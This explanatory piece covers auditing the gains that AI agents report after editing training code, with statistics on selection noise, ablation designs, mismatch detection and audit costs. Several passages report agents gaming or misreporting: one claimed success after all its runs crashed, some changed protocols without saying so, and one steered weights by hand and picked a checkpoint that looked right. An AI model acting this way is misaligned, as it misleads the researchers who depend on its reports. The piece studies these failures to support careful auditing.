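Testing more candidates at once makes it more likely that a useless edit will be accepted. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) models a loop that scores several candidates and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. With five useless candidates, independent noise and an exactly known current score, at least one candidate will look better 97% of the time. The paper is about prompts and other software around a fixed model, where the noise comes from the limited number of test questions. If the difference between two versions has a variance of 0.1 per question, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of about 3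 percentage points.

*PACE* (2026) measured the problem in agents that modify themselves. When these agents kept whatever scored better, they accepted between 13 and 21 modifications per run, and a check without random sampling found that 72% to 100% of these were not improvements. When they required statistical evidence, they accepted fewer than one per run. On the smallest model, the modifications that were not improvements lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Training code may behave differently, since nanochat's edits clearly helped as a group, but the rule of keeping whatever scores better is the same.

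### Repeated runs and tuning controls

In *Auto-FL-Research*, Roth, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write code for federated learning, in which several sites, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent tried up to 100 candidates per task. To check whether its gains were real, the researchers reran the selected code and the original code with five seeds each. The gains held up on four of five healthcare tasks and five of six tasks from another benchmark.

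The agent failed on one healthcare task, the breast-cancer dataset TCGA-BRCA. It had found a version with a strong score, but that version's average over five seeds fell back towards that of the original code. Five seeds per version are too few to rule out a small real gain.

Roth and colleagues also ran ordinary searches over settings such as the learning rate, with the same budget and a fixed architecture. On some tasks these searches achieved the same improvement, so the agent's freedom to write code wasn't needed there. Other gains depended on changes to the federated training method. This comparison is more useful for judging the complaint that agents only tune settings than the argument on Hacker News, where one commenter maintained that a standard tuning method would have found most of autoresearch's changes faster.

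When Roth and colleagues' agent got stuck, it had to read research papers and try an idea from them, and the log records when it did so. An improvement that follows might come from the paper's idea, or the agent might have found it anyway. They therefore say that an ablation would be needed to show what the reading caused.

### When the code departs from the plan

An agent's description of its edit can be wrong too. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, January 2026) describes agents that drifted from the planned method during implementation and fell back on defaults familiar from their training data. The score then comes from the code that ran, but the log or paper may still attribute it to the plan. Q-Prop had the same problem with code written by people, which divided one term and not the other.

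When an agent substitutes a familiar default for what the plan specified, the error is harder to notice than a random mistake because the code looks normal to a reader skimming it. For example, an agent might replace an unusual initialization with the library's standard one, and the program would still run. A later edit that "improves" the initialization may only restore what the plan asked for.

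### What a complete log makes possible

Despite these problems, an agent's log can be better evidence than most papers by people. Ning and colleagues record every submitted trial with its hypothesis, a summary of the code change, the score, the running time and the reason for any failure. The PPO paper didn't list the nine code-level optimizations, and many optimizer papers don't report how many settings the researchers tried for each method. With a complete log, readers can count the attempts and estimate how much of a gain could have come from selecting the best one.

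The failures are useful too, because papers seldom mention that a normalization step did nothing or that a change helped only after another one. When each experiment is a separate commit, anyone with enough computing power can run the code from before and after an edit with new seeds and measure the difference. Tucker and colleagues had to reconstruct such comparisons from published code.

Independent scoring matters as much as completeness. In all three searches by Ning and colleagues, software outside the editable code measured the result, so an agent couldn't improve its score by printing a better number. Roth and colleagues also use automatic checks to reject code that breaks the training protocol, but they concede that their system can't yet prove that an agent left alone the files it was forbidden to edit.

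## How to audit training code for the details that carry a gain

A complete log shows what an agent tried, but an auditor usually needs new training runs to find out which edits produced the gain. The earlier cases suggest five steps:

1. List every difference between the two programs that changes the computation, including defaults that nobody chose.
2. Give the comparison method the same details and the same amount of tuning.
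3. Where the code departs from its description, change the code to match and see whether the gain survives.
4. Have someone rebuild the program from the description alone.
5. Repeat the comparisons over several seeds.

Suppose an agent edits a program that trains a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, and the score rises from 100 to 111. The patch contains 12 edits. The gain comes from two of them, gradient clipping and learning-rate annealing, which the agent barely mentions in its summary. Both make the updates smaller, so either one alone produces most of the gain, raising the score to 110, and together they raise it to 111. The other ten edits have no effect, including a new loss function that the agent credits with the gain. At the start, the auditor doesn't know which edits matter or that two of them overlap.

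### List the differences, including the defaults

The patch shows only the lines that changed, so it can hide a change in a default setting. One of the 12 edits replaces PyTorch's Adam optimizer with AdamW. The two compute the same update when weight decay is 0, but the default weight decay is 0 for Adam and 0.01 for AdamW. The edit's only effect is therefore to turn on weight decay, at a value that doesn't appear in the patch. To catch changes like this, the auditor can have both programs print every setting they use, including defaults, and compare the printouts.

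The list also has to cover the surrounding software, such as library versions and number formats. When Hundal and colleagues compared PPO libraries, the library that supplies the games set the limit on episode length, so reading the PPO code would not have revealed it.

The auditor then puts each edit behind its own switch. The patched program should reproduce the original's numbers exactly when all 12 switches are off and the seed is the same. This check is a simple form of differential testing. If the numbers differ even though the hardware and kernels give repeatable results, the list is missing a difference.

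### Give the original program the same details and tuning

Comparing the patched program's score of 111 with the original's 100 credits the new loss with the whole patch's gain. The auditor therefore adds the other 11 edits to the program with the old loss, much as Engstrom and colleagues added PPO's details to TRPO. This version also scores 111, so the new loss adds nothing once the other edits are in place.

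If the agent tried 40 settings for its version, the original program should get 40 tries too. Suppose the extra tuning doesn't improve the original's score, so there are still 11 points to explain. If the tuning had raised that score to 106, only five points would have been left.

Equal tuning also matters in ablations. Removing gradient clipping may hurt performance only because the learning rate is now too high, and a lower one might restore it. Searching three learning rates for every version makes the comparison fairer but triples the number of runs.

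### Removing one edit at a time

Twelve edits that can each be switched on or off have 4,096 (2¹²) combinations, which would take 20,480 runs with five seeds each. Most researchers use a leave-one-out ablation instead. They train the full program and 12 versions that each lack one edit. These 13 settings take 65 runs with five seeds each.

In the example, removing one edit at a time gives a misleading result. The score falls from 111 to 110 without clipping, because annealing is still there, and it also falls to 110 without annealing. Removing any other edit leaves it at 111. Clipping and annealing seem to be worth one point each, although together they produced the 11-point gain. Dropping both as unimportant would return the score to 100.

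The auditor can spot the problem by adding up the losses. They total 2 points, far short of the 11-point gain, which suggests that some edits can replace one another. If the total is much larger than the gain, some edits probably depend on each other. If a patch has both kinds of interaction, the losses could still add up to roughly the gain by chance.

Adding each edit alone to the original program is a useful second test. It needs 13 more settings, and clipping and annealing would each show a 10-point gain. But it misses edits that work only in combination, so neither this test nor the first is reliable alone.

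Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report a similar result from a large real ablation in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. To build ScaleRL, a recipe for training language models to reason, they first tested changes on a GRPO-like starting recipe. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the sampling and training engines, raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. That gain is large compared with the margin of error of about 0.02 suggested by three repeat runs of the final recipe.

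They then removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, going back to the lower precision now made little difference, perhaps because ScaleRL's loss caps the importance weights, which may already limit the damage from the mismatch. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, however, ScaleRL did better with the 32-bit layer, so the leave-one-out result alone would have understated how much precision can matter.

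### Testing many edits in 32 runs

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the possible combinations. The table shows one that tests four of the edits in eight runs instead of 16. The runs cover all eight combinations of the first three edits, and the fourth is on whenever an odd number of the first three are on.

| Run | Clipping | Annealing | New loss | AdamW | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
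| 1 | off | off | off | off | 100 |
| 2 | on | off | off | on | 110 |
| 3 | off | on | off | on | 110 |
| 4 | on | on | off | off | 111 |
| 5 | off | off | on | on | 100 |
| 6 | on | off | on | off | 110 |
| 7 | off | on | on | off | 110 |
| 8 | on | on | on | on | 111 |

An edit's main effect is the average score of the runs that include it minus the average score of the runs that don't. For clipping this is 110.5 − 105 = 5.5, the same as for annealing. The new loss and AdamW both have a main effect of zero. Clipping adds 10 points without annealing and 1 point with it, and 5.5 is the average of those two gains.

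To measure the interaction between two edits, the auditor takes the average result of the runs with both edits on or both off and subtracts the average result of the runs with only one on. For clipping and annealing, the interaction is 105.5 − 110 = −4.5. The negative value means that the two edits together add less than the sum of what each adds alone.

But the new loss and AdamW are in the same state in exactly the same four runs, so the −4.5 could come from either pair, and you can't tell which from these eight runs. Statisticians call effects that share a comparison like this "aliased".

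To test all 12 edits in 32 runs, the auditor runs every combination of five edits and sets each of the other seven by the same odd-number rule, using a different group of three from those five. Five edits contain ten such groups, which is enough for the other seven. Minitab's *available 2 level factorial designs*, a reference table for a statistics program, lists a design of this size as resolution IV, which means that single effects are separate from pairwise interactions, but the interactions can be aliased with one another. Some aliasing is unavoidable because 32 runs allow only 31 independent comparisons. The 12 single edits use 12 of these, which leaves at most 19 for the 66 pairs.

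In the example, the 32 runs would show single effects of 5.5 each for clipping and annealing, zero for the other edits, and an interaction of −4.5 that several pairs could explain. Clipping and annealing are the most likely pair because only they have single effects. Testing the four on/off combinations of these two, with the other ten edits off, would confirm that they overlap.

Separating all the pairwise interactions from one another takes a resolution V design, which requires 256 runs for 12 to 17 switches, according to *Creating clear designs*. The auditor can instead start with only 16 runs, which can't distinguish the effects of single switches from pairwise interactions, and then decide whether to continue. *Mirror-Image foldover designs*, in NIST's engineering statistics handbook, describes how a second set of runs with every switch reversed separates the single effects from the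 interactions.

These designs assume that interactions among three or more edits are small, which may not be true of training code. In Engstrom and colleagues' ablation, PPO reached its highest rewards only with reward scaling, annealing and the right initialization. In a resolution IV design, a three-way interaction can be mistaken for the effect of a single other edit.

### When one edit depends on another

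Suppose one of the 12 edits computes a running mean and variance of the robot's observations, and another uses them to normalize the observations. The program crashes when the first is off and the second is on, as they would be in eight of the design's 32 runs. The simplest remedy is to treat the two edits as one, but then the audit can't measure what each contributes.

*DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that plans ablations around such dependencies. Before running anything, the agent writes down why each design decision should help, what it should change, and which other decisions it requires. The decisions form a directed acyclic graph, with arrows from each decision to those that require it and no loops. To test a decision, DAGLoop builds a control version with all of that decision's direct and indirect prerequisites, then compares it with the same version plus the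 decision.

For the normalization edit, the control would therefore include the running statistics. The statistics aren't expected to raise the score, so DAGLoop would check only that they are correct. If a benefit depends on several decisions together, DAGLoop tests them as a group and attributes the benefit to the group.

DAGLoop averaged 0.6459 on 36 tasks from the AutoLab benchmark, compared with 0.5831 for Terminus-2, another agent using the same language model, GLM-5.2. DAGLoop won 19 tasks, tied 7 and lost 10. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14% of the time. With the model's reasoning mode off, the gap was larger (0.5485 to 0.4266).

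The comparison has weaknesses that an audit looks for. DAGLoop's score on each task is one selected result, while the scores for Terminus-2 without reasoning are averages of two runs. Both agents ran without time limits, so they may have used different amounts of compute. Wang and colleagues note that the benchmark measures the complete system, so the lead could come from parts of DAGLoop other than its ablation planning.

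DAGLoop's records also show how a sound test can miss the main source of a gain. One task was to speed up a hash join, a database operation that matches rows from two tables. The final program cut the time from 75.8 seconds to 0.019. DAGLoop measured the gain from only one of the two changes, a faster row lookup that cut the time from 0.030 to 0.019 seconds. It checked the other change, a new index, only for correctness because the index was a prerequisite. But if the timings are comparable, the index accounted for nearly all of the time saved.

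In the 12-edit example, clipping and annealing don't require each other, so DAGLoop's method would test each against a control without the other and measure a 10-point gain for each. Their overlap would appear only when the complete program scored 111 instead of 120.

### Make the code follow its description

Tucker and colleagues corrected Q-Prop's code to match its paper and retrained, showing that the gain had depended on the discrepancy. The same test works on an agent's patch. If the agent reports that annealing lowers the learning rate to 10% of its peak, but the code lowers it to zero, the auditor sets the final rate to 10% of the peak and retrains.

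In this case the gain would survive, because clipping substitutes for annealing. The mismatch might still matter a great deal in a version without clipping. When the description omits a detail, the auditor has no described version to match the code to and has to remove the detail instead.

The auditor first has to find mismatches between the paper and the code, and language models have become much better at this. Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested 22 models on 92 real mismatches from published papers, taken from reproduction studies and complaints by users of the code. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 (46.7%). Details in the code but missing from the paper were the hardest to find, probably because code contains many choices that no paper needs to mention.

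In the same study, the stronger models were usually right when they did report a mismatch. In a sample of 20 papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported mismatches that weren't already known, and 94% of them were real. A mismatch reported by such a model is therefore worth checking, but finding none is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

Later in 2026, *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) got much better results on the same 92 cases by having some agents look in the code for claims from the paper and others look in the paper for notable steps from the code. The table gives results with GPT-5.4.

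| Method | Mismatches found | Reports that were correct | Tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 million |
| Several agents, basic version | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 million |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 million |

The basic version raised many false alarms. Some agents read too much into a vague sentence in the paper, and others reported trivial lines of code. Dude has the agents on the two sides question each other's readings and filters out details that seem unimportant. On 20 recent conference papers, Dude reported 45 genuine mismatches and the single model reported 29, with 3 false ones each.

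The filter is risky in this kind of audit because it may discard a trivial-looking detail that produces the gain. Without the filter, Dude found 81.5% of the mismatches, but the share of its reports that were correct fell to about 74%. An auditor with time to check false alarms might reasonably switch it off. The benchmark can't measure how many such details the filter would miss, because it excludes many of them, probably including AdamW's hidden weight decay.

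### Rebuild the program from its description

A second agent now rewrites the patch from the first agent's summary, without seeing the code. The summary covers the new loss in detail but barely mentions clipping or annealing, so the rebuilt program may score only about 100. That would mean either that the summary omits something important or that the second agent made a mistake.

A successful rebuild can also mislead the auditor. Gradient clipping is so common that the second agent might add it without being told to and score 110. The auditor would then conclude that the description was sufficient, even though the detail came from the agent's training data. The auditor therefore needs a separate list of differences for the rebuilt code.

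Agents also take shortcuts when they rebuild experiments. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, present ABE-Ralph, a system that first turns a reference paper into a "contract". This sets out the paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods, required components and expected scores. For one text-retrieval paper, for example, the right passage should be among the first 20 results 78% of the time, and the contract accepts anything from 73% to 80%. An agent then reproduces the experiment, and ABE-Ralph makes three checks:

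- The numbers should be close to the paper's, and the new method should still beat the comparison method.
- A language model reviews whether the experiment really tests the paper's claims.
- A program searches the code for the required components.

Across 30 reproductions of well-known methods, 93% ran robustly, but only 13 passed all three checks without a shortcut. The other 17 had at least one of these problems, and many had several:

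| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished experiment | 16 | the agent tested one of three required configurations |
| Unreported change to the protocol | 6 | the agent trained from scratch after a download of pretrained weights failed |
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | the comparison methods never ran |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | a cut-down network beat the full one on limited data |
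| Results under the wrong name | 2 | a script couldn't find correct scores |

The PPO reproduction was among the failures. All nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the agent still reported success at continuous control, based on a simple pole-balancing task with discrete actions.

Yu and colleagues tested the three checks by removing one at a time. The average quality score was 44.2 with all three. It fell by 5.5 points without the language model's review, 1.6 without the code search and 0.7 without the check on numbers. They conclude that checking the numbers is not enough. But this is another leave-one-out ablation, so the check on numbers may look unimportant only because the language model catches the same problems.

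A more basic limit is that the contract comes from the paper, so ABE-Ralph has no basis for checking details the paper omits. If the contract were based on the agent's summary, a rebuilt program without clipping or annealing would pass the search for required components because it contains the new loss. Only its score, about 10% too low, would reveal the omission, so the score check may matter most in this kind of audit even though it mattered least in the ablation.

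### Training agents to replicate papers

Rebuilding an experiment takes some judgement, because papers never specify everything. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. Their task collection, Replica, consists of 310 figures to reproduce from 100 papers on machine learning and its uses in science. For each figure, the agent gets the paper with that figure blacked out, one hour, and one-seventh of an H200 GPU. If the original experiment is too large for those limits, the agent has to design a faithful smaller one.

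The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding agent that runs on GPT-5.5. A language-model judge scores each attempt on criteria including how well the new figure matches the original, whether the experiment tests the claim, and whether the agent behaved honestly. By this measure, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of 68 science tasks, which it hadn't.

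In a task about networks that learn precise timing, training did not converge at first. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, used the starting weights and extra loss terms to steer the network, then picked a saved version that showed the expected result. Its figure would have been poor evidence that the paper's method was enough to produce that result, even if it looked right.

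The main doubt is about the judge, which supplied both Faraday's training reward and its final score. Its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The rank correlation was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means the judge and a human would order two attempts the same way about 60% of the time. Two humans agreed only slightly more, at 0.30, and the researchers had deliberately chosen tasks on which the judge disagreed with a simpler judge. In a separate test of 41 attempts that the judge strongly favored, experts preferred Faraday's to both rivals' in 29. Falck and colleagues say this result doesn't show what experts would prefer on average.

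Replica's results also depend on more than the paper's description. Its agents can use the internet, and the papers are well known, so an agent may learn a missing detail elsewhere. Conversely, an experiment scaled down to fit the one-hour limit can fail even when the paper is complete.

### Repeat the comparisons over seeds

The 111 that the agent recorded may be partly due to a lucky run, so it makes sense to run the original and the full patch on new seeds first. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, then with five seeds for each program, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A gain of 11 points is far larger than that.

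In the leave-one-out test, removing clipping lowers the score by only 1 point, well within the noise. Measuring a 1-point difference with a standard error of 0.5 would take 72 runs per configuration. With five seeds, the auditor would probably report that neither clipping nor annealing has a detectable effect.

The fractional design measures each effect more precisely than the leave-one-out test and needs fewer runs, because every run helps to measure every edit. Each single effect is estimated by comparing 16 runs with the other 16, so with one seed per setting the standard error is about 1.1 points. The effects of clipping and annealing are 5.5 points each, or about five standard errors. The leave-one-out test uses 65 runs, but only ten of them in each comparison.

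Running more seeds doesn't protect against false positives from testing many edits. If ten edits have no effect and each is tested independently at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is about 40%.

### Whether a working recipe needs an explanation

An engineer could object that most of this is unnecessary. If the patch scores 111 on fresh seeds, the company could use all 12 edits and put the audit's computing power towards finding the next improvement. Medicine and engineering have often relied on methods before anyone knew why they worked.

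ScaleRL gives this objection real support. Khatri and colleagues describe training progress with the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of computation C, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. They fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Nothing in the formula says why the recipe works. They also chose to keep components that seemed redundant, because these might add stability in other settings.

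But that prediction was for more training of the same model on the same data. A gain whose cause nobody has identified may disappear when something else changes. The 32-bit layer seemed unnecessary on the smaller model but helped on the larger, mixture-of-experts model. Someone who knew that the layer reduces rounding mismatch could have expected this, because rounding does more harm in mixture-of-experts models. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that do best at small scale fall behind with more computation.

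Publishing a wrong explanation also misdirects later research. If people believe that the new loss produced the 11 points, they will try to refine it, just as people who believed Q-Prop's original explanation had reason to refine its baseline. The agent could also avoid this harm by claiming only that the whole patch works.

An edit can also change behavior that the score doesn't measure. For example, GRPO's wrong answers were much longer than Dr. GRPO's at about the same accuracy, which an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed. Recording answer length and similar measurements during the same runs adds almost no work, and the auditor can then use the switches to find which edit is responsible.

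The objection is therefore strongest when the patch will only be used in the same program and at the same scale as in the agent's tests. In that case, fresh seeds and a few extra measurements may be enough. Anyone who wants to move the patch to another model, or publish an explanation of the gain, needs to know which edits matter.

### What an audit costs at large scale

The price of an audit depends mostly on the price of a training run. At the 16,000 GPU-hours of Khatri and colleagues' ablations, the designs for 12 edits would cost:

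| Design | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 32-run fractional design, one seed | 32 | 0.5 million |
| One edit removed at a time, five seeds | 65 | 1.0 million |
| Design that separates all pairs, one seed | 256 | 4.1 million |
| Every combination, five seeds | 20,480 | 328 million |

Every design in the table takes more GPU-hours than Khatri and colleagues' whole study, which used a little over 400,000. Few organizations could justify an audit that large for a single patch. For a small model that trains in one GPU-hour, the same 32 runs take only 32 GPU-hours.

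AI has lowered the cost of the other work. Reading a paper and its code with Dude takes about 0.76 million tokens, which cost less than $8 at an assumed $10 per million. A run of 16,000 GPU-hours costs $48,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Human experts cost much more than the tokens. Falck and colleagues paid each expert £150 for every set of attempts the expert ranked. In *AblateCell* (2026), which tests an agent that reproduces and then ablates models of cells, six experts had two hours per task.

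Cheap AI labour makes it practical to list the differences, add switches, look for mismatches and write an independent version for almost every important patch. It doesn't make the large training runs cheaper, and it may produce more patches that need testing.

A sensible compromise is to run the fractional design on a small model and test only the edits that appear to matter most at full scale. In the example, that means four large runs: the full patch, the patch without clipping, without annealing, and without both. With one seed each, they would take 64,000 GPU-hours. If the progress curve fits well, the auditor could halve the compute by stopping each run halfway and extrapolating, as Khatri and colleagues did from 8,000 to 16,000 hours. The small runs could still miss an edit that matters only in a large model, as the 32-bit layer seemed to. The auditor should add a large run for any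 edit with a known reason to matter more at scale, even if it had no effect in the small runs.
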